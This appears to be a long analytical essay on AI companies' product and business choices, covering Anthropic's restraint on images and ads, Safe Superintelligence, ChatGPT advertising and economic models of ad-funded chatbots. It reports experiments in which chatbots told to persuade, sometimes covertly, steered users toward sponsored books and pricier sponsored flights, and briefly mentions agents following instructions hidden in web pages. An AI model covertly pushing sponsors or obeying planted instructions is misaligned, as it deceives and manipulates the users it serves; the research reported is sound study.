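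Anthropic has since launched consumer products, which weakens the idea that it isn't interested in consumers. Krieger said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Is Making Claude Chatbot More Appealing to Consumers* (2026) that from late 2025 the company had employees working on Claude's answers about health, travel and recipes. In January 2026, it let paying American users connect their health and fitness data. In November, it launched Personal Finance, which lets paying users in the United States link their bank accounts, although Claude can't move money. Claude Duet, an agent that watches a person's apps and suggests things to do, came out in October as a limited preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as a product for professionals and small business owners, but individual subscriptions include it, and MacRumors presents it as an answer to similar agents from Meta and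 OpenAI.

All of these are practical tools, as Krieger had said Anthropic's products would be. They also show that Anthropic will launch a risky consumer product when it thinks the product is useful enough. An agent that reads someone's email and sends messages can leak private information or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. In response, Anthropic added safeguards and started with a waiting list.

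Anthropic handled its browser extension in a similar way. White said that while building the extension, Anthropic discovered new ways for attackers to hide instructions, so it first released the extension to a small group of users who understood the risks. After months of testing, the company opened it to subscribers on its Max plan in November 2025 and to all paying subscribers in December. Anthropic has not described a comparable danger or comparable tests for image generation, or said under what conditions it would launch an image generator.

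Motion users can also open their animations in outside tools, including those from Runway and Luma AI, which generate video. Anthropic's customers evidently have some use for generated video, and Anthropic is content for them to get it elsewhere. A company that considered such video too harmful would probably not make it so easy to get. The arrangement suits a company that wants to use its own chips and staff for other things.

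The evidence therefore favours focus as the main reason, along with cost for video. Amodei's worry about incentives may well be sincere, but it doesn't pass the test. Outsiders can't tell whether a generator would have been profitable for Anthropic, and the company has expressed a preference without making a commitment. It has at least kept to that preference through a year when it was trying to attract consumers and an image generator would presumably have helped.

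### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company aims to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. When the founders announced the company, they said that this would be its only product and that its business model would keep its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

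Investors have paid for this so far. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in spring 2025 at a reported $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy it that year. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive and said the company would continue its work. In November 2025 it still had no product on sale.

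Safe Superintelligence stated its reason clearly and in advance, which Anthropic did not do for Claude or for images. What it gave up is less clear. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 exceeded its revenue, and a new chatbot from a small company would probably have lost money too, so selling nothing may have been cheaper than competing, at least in the short run. The company also turned down whatever Meta was prepared to pay. That was a sacrifice if the founders thought the offer was generous, but anyone who expected the company to be worth far more later would also have refused.

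Sutskever has also defended the plan as efficient. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he argued that larger companies devote much of their computing to serving customers and much of their staff time to sales and product features. A company with no customers can use nearly all of its chips for research, so $3 billion buys more research than one might expect. This argument for focus would appeal even to a company with no particular interest in safety.

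In the same interview, he gave two reasons the company might release something earlier. Superintelligence might take much longer than expected, which would make it hard to go without revenue. People might also benefit from seeing powerful AI at work, because it is hard to prepare for something they have only read about. If the company does start selling a product, its reason will matter. Releasing one to help the public prepare could itself be a safety measure, while releasing one because money is running out would show that the company's commitment to hold back depended on its funding.

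### Shortage as a rival explanation

A sceptic might argue that these companies lacked the chips, staff or customers to launch a product and later described this as a principle. This is plausible for Claude in 2022, because a company of about 50 people would have struggled to provide the moderation, customer support and computing for a service used by millions. ChatGPT's launch removed the fear of starting a race, but Anthropic took another three and a half months to release Claude. Safety testing may explain that delay, but so may the ordinary work of getting a product ready.

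Staff shortages don't fully explain the delay. Anthropic could have opened a waiting list or sold access to a few developers, which would have taken far fewer people than running a free service for everyone. It could also have paid for a good deal of computing with the $500 million that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had invested through his company FTX. Perrigo describes a deliberate decision about a finished model. His account relies heavily on people at Anthropic, but it fits the company's earlier warnings about hasty deployment. Fear of a race was probably the main reason for the delay, with the small staff making it easier to accept and perhaps longer.

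On images, sceptics argue that Claude has few consumers and Anthropic has few chips to spare. But Anthropic's weak consumer demand in 2026 may be partly the result of its own restraint, if it lost consumers by holding Claude back and then avoiding entertainment. Any unpopular company could similarly claim that it had chosen not to be popular. The claim is more convincing when the company described the choice before customers went elsewhere. Krieger did this in part when he ruled out a mass entertainment service in 2025, although ChatGPT was already well ahead by then.

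As Anthropic has grown, a lack of staff or money has also become a weaker explanation for why it has no image generator. It had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 two years later, according to Kahn. With its present revenue, it could afford to build an image generator or buy a company that makes one. But growth has also made its chips more valuable, because more coding customers are waiting to use them. Anthropic may still be leaving images out because it earns more by using the chips for coding.

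## Whether advertising is compatible with a helpful assistant

Anthropic never promised to stay out of image generation, but it has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. The promise comes from Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, an announcement of February 2026. Users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and advertisers will neither influence Claude's answers nor place products in them. Anthropic's argument has four premises:

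- People confide in assistants.
- Advertising adds a second aim to each answer.
- Even ads kept apart from the answers reward a company for the time people spend with its product.
- Advertising incentives, once they exist, tend to expand.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT the same month. It accepts some of these premises but thinks the right rules can deal with the resulting problems.

### How ads in ChatGPT work

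The ads run on ChatGPT's two cheapest plans, Free and Go. Go costs $8 a month in the United States and allows more use than Free. Businesses, schools and subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the rules in January, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the details alongside the first American test on 9 February.

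To find an ad to show below ChatGPT's answer, OpenAI's ad system compares the available ads with the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, with past chats and the ads that person has clicked on before. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If several advertisers compete, the most relevant ad appears first, labeled as sponsored. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no chats or personal details.

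OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are minors, and it does not place ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Users can dismiss an ad, turn off personalization or delete their ad data. People on the free plan can also opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages.

The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad by August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Many of these ads reach people who aren't yet shopping. Dave Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad sales, said in AdExchanger's *At Its First-Ever Cannes* that around 20% of questions have a direct commercial purpose, but that many others, such as when to take a family trip to the Alps, might lead to one. Similarweb also found that 83% of the queries that trigger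 an ad in ChatGPT would never have triggered a Google Shopping ad, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026).

OpenAI first charged advertisers per thousand views. In May it let them pay per click instead, and it later added bidding based on results such as purchases. Most campaigns now use one of these two newer methods, which affects what kind of conversation earns OpenAI money.

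### What people tell an assistant

Anthropic found that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude concern sensitive or deeply personal matters that people might discuss with a trusted adviser. It argues that this openness makes people easier to influence than they are on a search engine. OpenAI largely agrees. Its vice president of monetization, Benji Shomair, said in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that he knew of no company that had brought ads into "as intimate an environment as ChatGPT".

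OpenAI replies that advertisers can't see conversations and that ads stay away from sensitive topics. But its own ad system still uses conversations to choose ads. The rule on sensitive topics covers where ads may appear, but the system can also use past chats. A conversation about insomnia could in principle affect the ad under a question about furniture a week later, unless OpenAI also excludes sensitive chats when it matches ads to users. Clicks can also reveal information to advertisers. For example, a wedding photographer can guess what a visitor who arrives from a ChatGPT ad has been discussing.

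Some people may respond to advertising by confiding less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), a formal economic model of ad-funded chatbots, cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants by the research firm Zappi, in which 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures remained strong, but it did not publish the figures. Dugan said in June that people were dismissing ads far less often than at first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s $100 billion ad bet*. The ads may have become more relevant, or people may have got used to ignoring them.

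Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize the ads they see across its apps. Advertisers have no part in the chatbot's answers, so Anthropic's worry about a second aim applies less here. Its worry about people confiding in a chatbot applies more, because what they say helps Meta sell advertising elsewhere. Meta can therefore gain from a long and personal conversation even if it contains no ads. Ji and colleagues also describe milder versions at Google, which uses both the search query and the AI-written answer to choose ads for its AI Overviews, and at Microsoft, which uses signals from conversations.

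### A second aim in each answer

Anthropic's example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore possible causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom environment, based on what might help that person most. A company that sells advertising also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Helping the user and making a sale are compatible if the user needs a new mattress, but they conflict if the user needs to drink less coffee. The user may not be able to tell which aim led to the recommendation.

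OpenAI replies that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Under its rules, the sleep question would probably count as a health topic and carry no ad. Anthropic's commercials for the Super Bowl, the American football final, were further from OpenAI's practice. In one, a fitness trainer answers a question about abdominal muscles by selling insoles that make people taller. In another, a therapist interrupts advice about a man's mother to recommend a dating site. Altman called Anthropic "dishonest", AIChief reported. His criticism had some merit, since OpenAI had already ruled out ads inside answers.

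Ads can technically be kept separate from an assistant's answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the model writes its whole answer without ads. Advertisers bid beforehand on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines. The system estimates how well each category fits each gap in the text, runs an auction and inserts finished ads that the company has already checked. Advertisers cannot change the wording of the answer or see the user's question.

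But a company could still favour advertising when it trains its models. Suppose it tests two versions of a model and one mentions products slightly more often. The ads below that version's answers would probably earn more, and the company might choose it without any advertiser asking. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. Anthropic also argues that advertising could have unintended effects, because developers don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into behaviour.

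Most experiments have had the model itself promote a product, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. The largest, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made one book in five "sponsored" at random, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of those guesses that were right, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

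| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

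There was no statistically significant difference in the share of people who chose a sponsored book between a search page and a chatbot that described every book neutrally. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The models praised sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. That link may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics.

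These results support Anthropic's fear about answers that promote products, and they also support OpenAI's claim that an ad kept apart from the answer is much less of a problem. The evidence that labels help is weaker, because warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the effect by 5.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. OpenAI says its ads are both labelled and separate from answers, and the separation probably protects users more than the labels do.

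Salvi and colleagues found little sign that people ended up with books they valued less. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and hardly changed in the group that had used the search page. The books cost $7.40 on average, so a poor choice did little harm. The researchers could not say whether people would be as easy to steer when buying something expensive, or after using the same assistant for months.

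*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. It repeated the test with 12 models, running each experiment 100 times per model, and found a similar overall rate. Users could largely avoid the effect by adding a short request of their own. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the ten open models, and to zero in the two from OpenAI. But users have to suspect a problem before they would try this.

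Other experiments have measured trust. According to Ji and colleagues, Qin, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that users trusted a chatbot less when it disclosed advertising for a product they had explicitly asked about, because it seemed less neutral. Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues (2024) worked ads into a chatbot's answers in *Ads that Talk Back*, a user study with six conditions. Most participants noticed the products but did not necessarily recognize them as advertising. They rated a chatbot with ads as more biased and less trustworthy, and a disclosure lowered their trust further. Only three people clicked the link that explained the advertising.

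If both findings hold up, companies lose some trust when they label ads honestly but may escape notice when they hide ads in answers, which gives them a reason to make labels less conspicuous. OpenAI's report of unchanged trust suggests that the loss may be small when the ad sits below the answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) comes closer to testing that case. It keeps the question, answer and ad the same and places the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, so any difference in people's preferences comes from the position.

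### Whether separate ads reward time spent

Anthropic argues that even ads outside the assistant's answers give a company a reason to maximize how long and how often people use its product. The most useful conversation may be a short one, which has room for fewer ads. OpenAI said in its January principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its February list of what "will always remain true" covered independent answers, private conversations and user control, but left out time spent. The omission may mean little, since OpenAI said the earlier principles still applied.

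How strong the incentive is depends on how advertisers pay:

profit per answer = (share of answers with an ad × revenue per ad) − inference cost

Every answer with an ad brings in money when advertisers pay for views, but when they pay for clicks, the average revenue per ad is the click rate times the price of a click. Suppose that 26% of answers carry an ad, people click on 1% of those ads, and a click costs $2 (the last two figures are invented). The average answer then earns about half a cent. If an answer costs one cent to generate, a longer conversation loses money unless it makes a click more likely.

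Charging advertisers per click therefore gives a company less reason to keep people talking and more reason to steer the conversation toward something they might buy. The company still has reason to make people return often, because someone who habitually asks ChatGPT everything will also ask it what to buy.

Social media is the usual cautionary example. A typical feed-ranking system predicts how likely a person is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each post. It weights these predictions, adds them up and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose with the newest posts from the accounts people followed. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political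 posts it picked.

Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. People spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The evidence that ranking for engagement increases use is stronger than the evidence that it changes what people believe. Teenagers' mental health is a separate matter. Meta knew from internal research, leaked in 2021, that Instagram could harm teenage girls, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. The states' lawsuits over such harm led to the 2026 settlement.

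ChatGPT differs from a feed in ways that should reduce the danger. Each response costs OpenAI money to generate, so the company has less to gain from idle use. People also tend to open ChatGPT with a task in mind. As Dugan put it, "They're not coming to ChatGPT to scroll." They can often tell whether it has done the task, and they can easily try a rival assistant. Search advertising is a closer comparison because it also depends on what someone is looking for at that moment, and Google has sold it for decades without making people search for hours.

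In other ways a chatbot could do more harm than a feed. It writes each reply for one person, using what that person has told it, while a social network chooses among posts that other people wrote. It also often gives a single recommendation, whereas readers of a feed or search results can compare several sources. Many people use chatbots for company rather than for tasks, and these users behave more like the users of a feed.

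### Growth and the pressure to expand

Anthropic accepts that opt-in or more transparent ads might avoid some of its concerns, but its last argument, based on history, is that advertising tends to expand once a company builds it into revenue targets. OpenAI has already reversed itself once on advertising in a chatbot, which Altman had called "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (quoted in Salvi and colleagues).

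OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown quickly from nothing. The Daily Upside reported annualized revenue of $100 million in late March, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced $1 billion on 31 August. Friar put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The table compares these figures with OpenAI's total annualized revenue at the nearest available date.

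| 2026 | Advertising run rate | OpenAI's total run rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $0.1 billion | about $25 billion (February) | 0.4% |
| 31 August | $1 billion | about $40 billion | 2.5% |
| November, before the holidays | $2 billion | about $50 billion | 4% |
| Cyber Monday | $3 billion | about $50 billion | 6% |

The $3 billion in the last row is misleading because it projects ad sales from Cyber Monday alone over a full year. Friar acknowledged this and said it would take time for such a pace to become normal, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* (in Chinese). OpenAI sold about $8 million of ads that day, which is one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to the size of the business, and Google sells that much advertising in two or three days.

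OpenAI told investors in April that it expected $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS. It will probably fall far short of the 2026 forecast. If the run rate rose steadily between the dates in the table and then stayed at $3 billion until the end of December, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion that year. To reach $100 billion with a billion users, OpenAI would have to earn $100 a year from each, compared with about $2 at the November pace.

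OpenAI's advertising business has expanded much as Anthropic predicted. It went from one country in February to more than 40 by the end of August and about 90 by December, with over 100,000 advertisers. In February, OpenAI spoke of guardrails against narrow targeting, but by August advertisers could target people by location and through "custom audiences", which are chosen groups of people, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI promises always to sell an ad-free plan but has left open whether other paid plans might carry ads, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

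So far OpenAI has kept its most important rule, that ads stay separate from answers, at least officially. Shomair still described them as separate in November. He ranked user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last, and said OpenAI had refused some of its partners' requests. New formats will put pressure on the rule. OpenAI said in January that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying, and in August that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. A conversation with an ad can still be separate from ChatGPT's own answers if users know which one they are talking to. But it is more like the persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than a line of text under an answer is, and labels did little to help people in that experiment.

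Advertising companies have a poor record of keeping their promises. Digiday cites Facebook, which settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, in 2011 over its privacy promises. Data on up to 87 million of its users later reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. OpenAI's ten months of good conduct, when advertising was at most about 5% of its revenue, are weak evidence of how it would behave if ads brought in $100 billion.

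### Free access and the cost of refusing ads

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it helps fund ChatGPT for the more than a billion weekly users who can't or won't pay. Altman accused Anthropic of making an expensive product for "rich people" and claimed that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the entire United States.

Anthropic has a free version too. It says it invests in smaller models to keep that version good, offers discounts to nonprofits, and may introduce cheaper subscriptions or regional prices. These measures fall far short of serving a billion people. A cheaper plan still excludes people who can pay nothing, and a free service without ads needs another source of money to cover its computing costs.

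But advertising currently pays for only part of ChatGPT's free access. Investors and paying customers funded the free version for more than three years before OpenAI sold any ads. At $2 billion a year, ads would cover about 17 days of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss. The argument is stronger for the future, because investors won't cover such losses forever and, without ads, OpenAI might have to tighten the limits on free use. But the more OpenAI depends on ads to fund free access, the harder it will be to turn down a profitable ad format.

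Anthropic gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. Claude has about a seventh of ChatGPT's American audience, according to Emarketer's forecast. If Claude earned as much ad revenue per user as ChatGPT did in November, it would bring in about $300 million a year, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. Professional users may be worth more to advertisers, but even several times that amount would be small for Anthropic. The promise not to run ads also brought publicity. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, after the Super Bowl commercials, according to Appfigures data cited by AdExchanger.

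Anthropic announced its reasons in advance, which makes the promise easier to check than its silence on images. But it left room to change its policy, writing "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons", and did not say what might make it reconsider. The promise would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities if Claude gained a mass audience and still carried no ads.

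Shopping could test the promise sooner. Anthropic wants Claude to find products and complete purchases when users ask, and holds that the user rather than an advertiser should start the transaction. If shops paid Anthropic a commission on those purchases, it would have a financial interest in what Claude recommended, even without ads.

### What the law requires

The worst case, a chatbot that secretly favours sponsors, would probably already break American rules, because FTC policy treats advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into believing that it is independent or impartial. That policy doesn't settle what to do about a chatbot that discloses its sponsors and still persuades people. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to separate recommendations from commercial aims, have independent auditors check the models' instructions, or limit the persuasive techniques that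 shopping agents can use.

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI already has a similar rule. The bill would stop OpenAI from dropping it if revenue fell short, and would bind competitors that have made no such promise. The ban's effect would depend largely on how well companies can tell a user's age. It would not protect adults, who are the only people shown ads in ChatGPT if OpenAI's age checks work.

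The European Union has gone further, though advertising was not its main concern. On 31 August, it made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act, Mint reported. This tier covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI had four months to comply. It must identify and reduce risks, including those to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. If advertising led OpenAI to make ChatGPT harder to stop using, that could count as a risk to well-being even if every ad were clearly labelled.

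## What economic models say about advertising and subscriptions

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for wider access to ChatGPT, and Anthropic argues that advertising makes an assistant less helpful. Both can be right, and economists have built mathematical models to work out who gains and who loses in that case. These models can't establish how large either effect is in practice, but they show which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

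The earliest models were about broadcasting. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, and later Peitz and Valletti (2008) studied the trade-off between running more advertisements and losing viewers who dislike them. A television programme costs the same to make however many people watch it, and every viewer sees the same thing, whereas an AI company pays for each answer and can give some users better answers than others. Ji and colleagues built their model around that difference.

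### How a single company would design its plans

In the model, a company with no rivals offers a menu of plans, each with a quality, an amount of advertising and a price. Quality covers how capable the AI is, how long it reasons and how much people may use it. Higher quality takes more computing, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Advertising earns more money when the answers are better, because people reveal more about what they might buy in a good conversation. But it also reduces quality, either because people trust the answers less or because they withhold information the assistant needs.

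Users differ in how much they value quality. The company knows how these values are spread across the population but not what any particular person would pay, so it has to let people choose their own plan. When it improves a cheap plan, it must therefore cut the prices of the expensive plans to keep their users from switching to the cheap one.

The virtual value of a user is what one more unit of quality for that user is worth to the company after subtracting these price cuts. If θ is how much the user values quality, it is:

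v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users who value quality at θ or less, so 1 − F(θ) is the share who value it more, all of whom will need a price cut. f(θ) measures how many users are at θ, and these users will pay for the improvement. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes v = 2θ − 1. A user with θ = 0.4 would pay 0.4 for another unit of quality, but providing it would cost the company 0.6 in price cuts for others, so the virtual value is −0.2. A company that sells only subscriptions offers nothing to users with θ below 0.5, even if they would pay more than the cost of computing.

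### A worked illustration

Suppose that a full load of ads destroys 20% of quality and earns 0.1 for each unit of quality. (These figures are invented.) If *q* is quality, α is the ad load from 0 to 1, and computing costs *q*²/2, the company's profit from a user, after the price cuts for others, is:

v × q × (1 − 0.2α) + 0.1 × q × α − q²/2

Without ads, the best quality is *q* = v, so service starts at θ = 0.5. Adding a full load of ads changes profit by *q* × (0.1 − 0.2v). This raises profit when v is below 0.5, so everyone served with a θ below 0.75 sees ads. With ads, the best quality is *q* = 0.8v + 0.1, which is positive when v is above −0.125, so service starts at about θ = 0.44 instead of 0.5.

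Access widens in this case, but ad-free subscribers get the same service at the same price as before, so it doesn't show the further result of Ji and colleagues that these subscribers lose. They lose only if ads also earn something regardless of quality, as they would if advertisers paid for every view. The last column of the table adds this revenue, at $2.50 per user for a full load of ads and less for lighter loads. Full quality is assumed to be worth $100 to the most demanding user. Each entry gives the useful quality left after any damage from ads, followed by the price.

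| Value of quality (θ) | Subscriptions only | With ads | With ads that also earn a flat amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no useful service | no useful service | no useful service |
| 0.5 | no useful service | 8% for $3.75 | 8% for $3.75 |
| 0.6 | 20% for $11.00 | 21% for $10.79 | 21% for $10.79 |
| 0.8 | 60% for $39.00 | 60% for $39.00 | 50% for $31.13 |
| 1.0 | 100% for $75.00 | 100% for $75.00 | 100% for $76.25 |

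In the last column, the company puts some ads on the middle plans, and only users with θ above about 0.90 see no ads. The user at 0.8 pays less, but the lower price doesn't make up for the loss in quality. The user at 1.0 still sees no ads and gets the same service, but the company can charge $1.25 more because the plan this user could switch down to is worse. Consumer surplus, the total benefit to users after paying, rises by about 3% in the first case with ads and falls by about 2.5% in the second.

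### Wider access, caps on ads and cheaper computing

Ji and colleagues first find that advertising can widen access for some people while leaving others worse off, if two conditions hold. Better answers must make ads more valuable, since otherwise the company has no reason to improve a plan for people with a negative virtual value. Advertising must also earn little enough that the company still wants to offer an ad-free plan. When both hold, everyone on a partly ad-supported or ad-free plan is worse off than under subscriptions alone, while at least some of those who see full advertising gain. Consumer surplus plus the company's profit always rises. This total can rise even when users as a group lose, because it counts their higher payments as the company's gain.

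Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users than either a ban or no limit. In one example, where a full load of ads destroys 90% of quality, consumer surplus is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 when the company may use up to 78% of the maximum load. The limit makes the lower plans more useful, which forces the company to charge premium users less, and the remaining ads still help pay for quality.

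The ads in that example are unusually destructive. Whenever some people get no useful service even with advertising, as in the illustration above, introducing a slight limit on ads makes users worse off overall. The model therefore supports a cap mainly where ads seriously damage answers, and gives much less support for limiting labelled ads that leave the answer unchanged. It also covers only the amount of advertising. Keeping ads out of answers is a different policy, because it would reduce the damage from each ad.

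The third finding is that as computing costs fall, the company raises quality, shows each user the same number of ads or fewer, and makes more plans ad-free. Its advertising revenue can still grow, because each remaining ad appears beside a better answer and earns more. The general proof assumes that the value of ads keeps rising in proportion to quality and that the highest possible quality rises as costs fall. Ji and colleagues also tried a version in which better answers add less and less to the value of an ad. In that version, halving the computing cost raised advertising revenue by 3.6%, but they do not claim that every fall in cost would raise revenue.

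In one model with three groups of users and a fixed limit on quality, a company first adds a useful free plan as advertising becomes far more profitable, and later merges its plans. In the extreme case, everyone gets the same free service with a full load of ads, but only when an improvement in quality is worth more to advertisers than to the user who values it most. ChatGPT's mix of ad-supported and ad-free plans is far from this extreme.

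Ji and colleagues assume rather than measure how much ads reduce quality, and they acknowledge evidence that the loss may be small. In *Ads that Talk Back*, the user study by Tang and colleagues, participants sometimes preferred answers with hidden ads, and adding ads changed most measures of the model's performance only slightly.

The damage also depends on how the company sells its ads. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) proposes an auction with a minimum bid that rises when an ad is less relevant or when good ad-free material is available, so irrelevant ads rarely get in. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes letting advertisers influence the answer one token at a time. The paper reports that quality held up in simulations, but the design abandons the separation between ads and answers that OpenAI promises.

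### Deciding whether to show an ad under each answer

A company can also decide about ads separately for each question. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that answers each question from a non-paying user either with an ad or without one. Both answers cost the same to generate. The ad earns money immediately if the user reads the answer, while an ad-free answer makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The best policy is to show an ad when:

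expected revenue from the ad ≥ user's future value after an ad-free answer − user's future value after an answer with an ad

Suppose, with invented figures, that an ad earns 2 cents on average and a new subscriber is worth $200 in future profit. If leaving the ad out of an answer raises the chance of subscribing by one in 5,000, that is worth 4 cents, so the company earns more without the ad. At one in 50,000, it is worth only 0.4 cents, and the company earns more by showing the ad. Questions with commercial value therefore get more ads, and users who strongly dislike ads see fewer. People who are unlikely ever to pay see more, other things being equal.

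Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Showing ads with every answer earned the most early on but drove users away and slowed the growth of subscriptions. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but gave up the early revenue. The most profitable policy lay between the two. Switching to ad-free answers later did not recover what the company had lost by starting with too many ads.

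Part of this result comes from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that only ad-free answers add to the experience that leads people to stay and subscribe, so a helpful answer with an ad underneath adds nothing. That seems too pessimistic about ads like ChatGPT's. In the model, seeing more ads also makes people more likely to subscribe, presumably to escape them, which gives the company some reason to make its free version annoying. Because the users are simulated, we can't learn from them how strong either effect is for real users.

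The two models differ on how cheaper computing affects advertising. In Ji and colleagues' model, it leads to fewer ads. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the effect on someone close to subscribing depends on which plan becomes cheaper to run. If it is the free plan, the company has less reason to move that person quickly to a paid plan and is more likely to show an ad. If it is the paid plan, a subscriber is worth more and the company is more likely to leave the ad out. Falling inference costs therefore don't clearly favour either side of the argument about advertising.

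### How revenue affects content moderation

Neither model includes harmful content. In the closest work on that subject, *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) model how much offensive material a profit-seeking social media platform would remove. Users differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. People enjoy posting, and those with more extreme views enjoy it more, but everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform deletes everything above a chosen cutoff, and the people who would have posted it leave.

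An advertising platform wants as many users as possible, so it deletes extreme posts only if this attracts more moderate users than it drives away. A subscription platform also cares about how much each user will pay. It can earn more from a smaller group with less to offend them. If a user's basic enjoyment of reading is *v* and people care little about posting, the most profitable cutoffs are:

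- Advertising: √(2v)
- Subscriptions: √(2v/3)

With *v* = 0.24, the advertising platform keeps all content up to 0.69 on the scale, while the subscription platform keeps only content below 0.40. If people get no enjoyment from posting, the best cutoff for users as a group is 0.49, so the advertising platform is too lax and the subscription platform is too strict.

A subscription platform can moderate more strictly than an advertising platform, but it is also more likely not to moderate at all. When people care more about posting, the subscription fee keeps out many moderate users, and those who remain mind extreme posts less. An advertising platform may still find moderation worthwhile because moderate users pay nothing to join. Yildirim, Zhang and Liu give Gab and MeWe as examples of subscription platforms that moderate little.

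Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with the written policies of 103 platforms. Only two had no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Across all the platforms, those funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules. These findings fit the model, but two platforms is a very small sample, and a written policy is weak evidence of how strictly a platform enforces it. Liu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

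Liu and colleagues also found that an advertising platform might prefer a filter that makes mistakes, even if a perfect one cost nothing. An imperfect filter can remove enough extreme posts to keep moderate users but miss enough to keep some extreme users. This happens only when people don't mind much if the platform deletes their posts. A subscription platform always prefers the perfect filter, because it can charge more for a better service. The researchers established part of this result by numerical calculation rather than a general proof.

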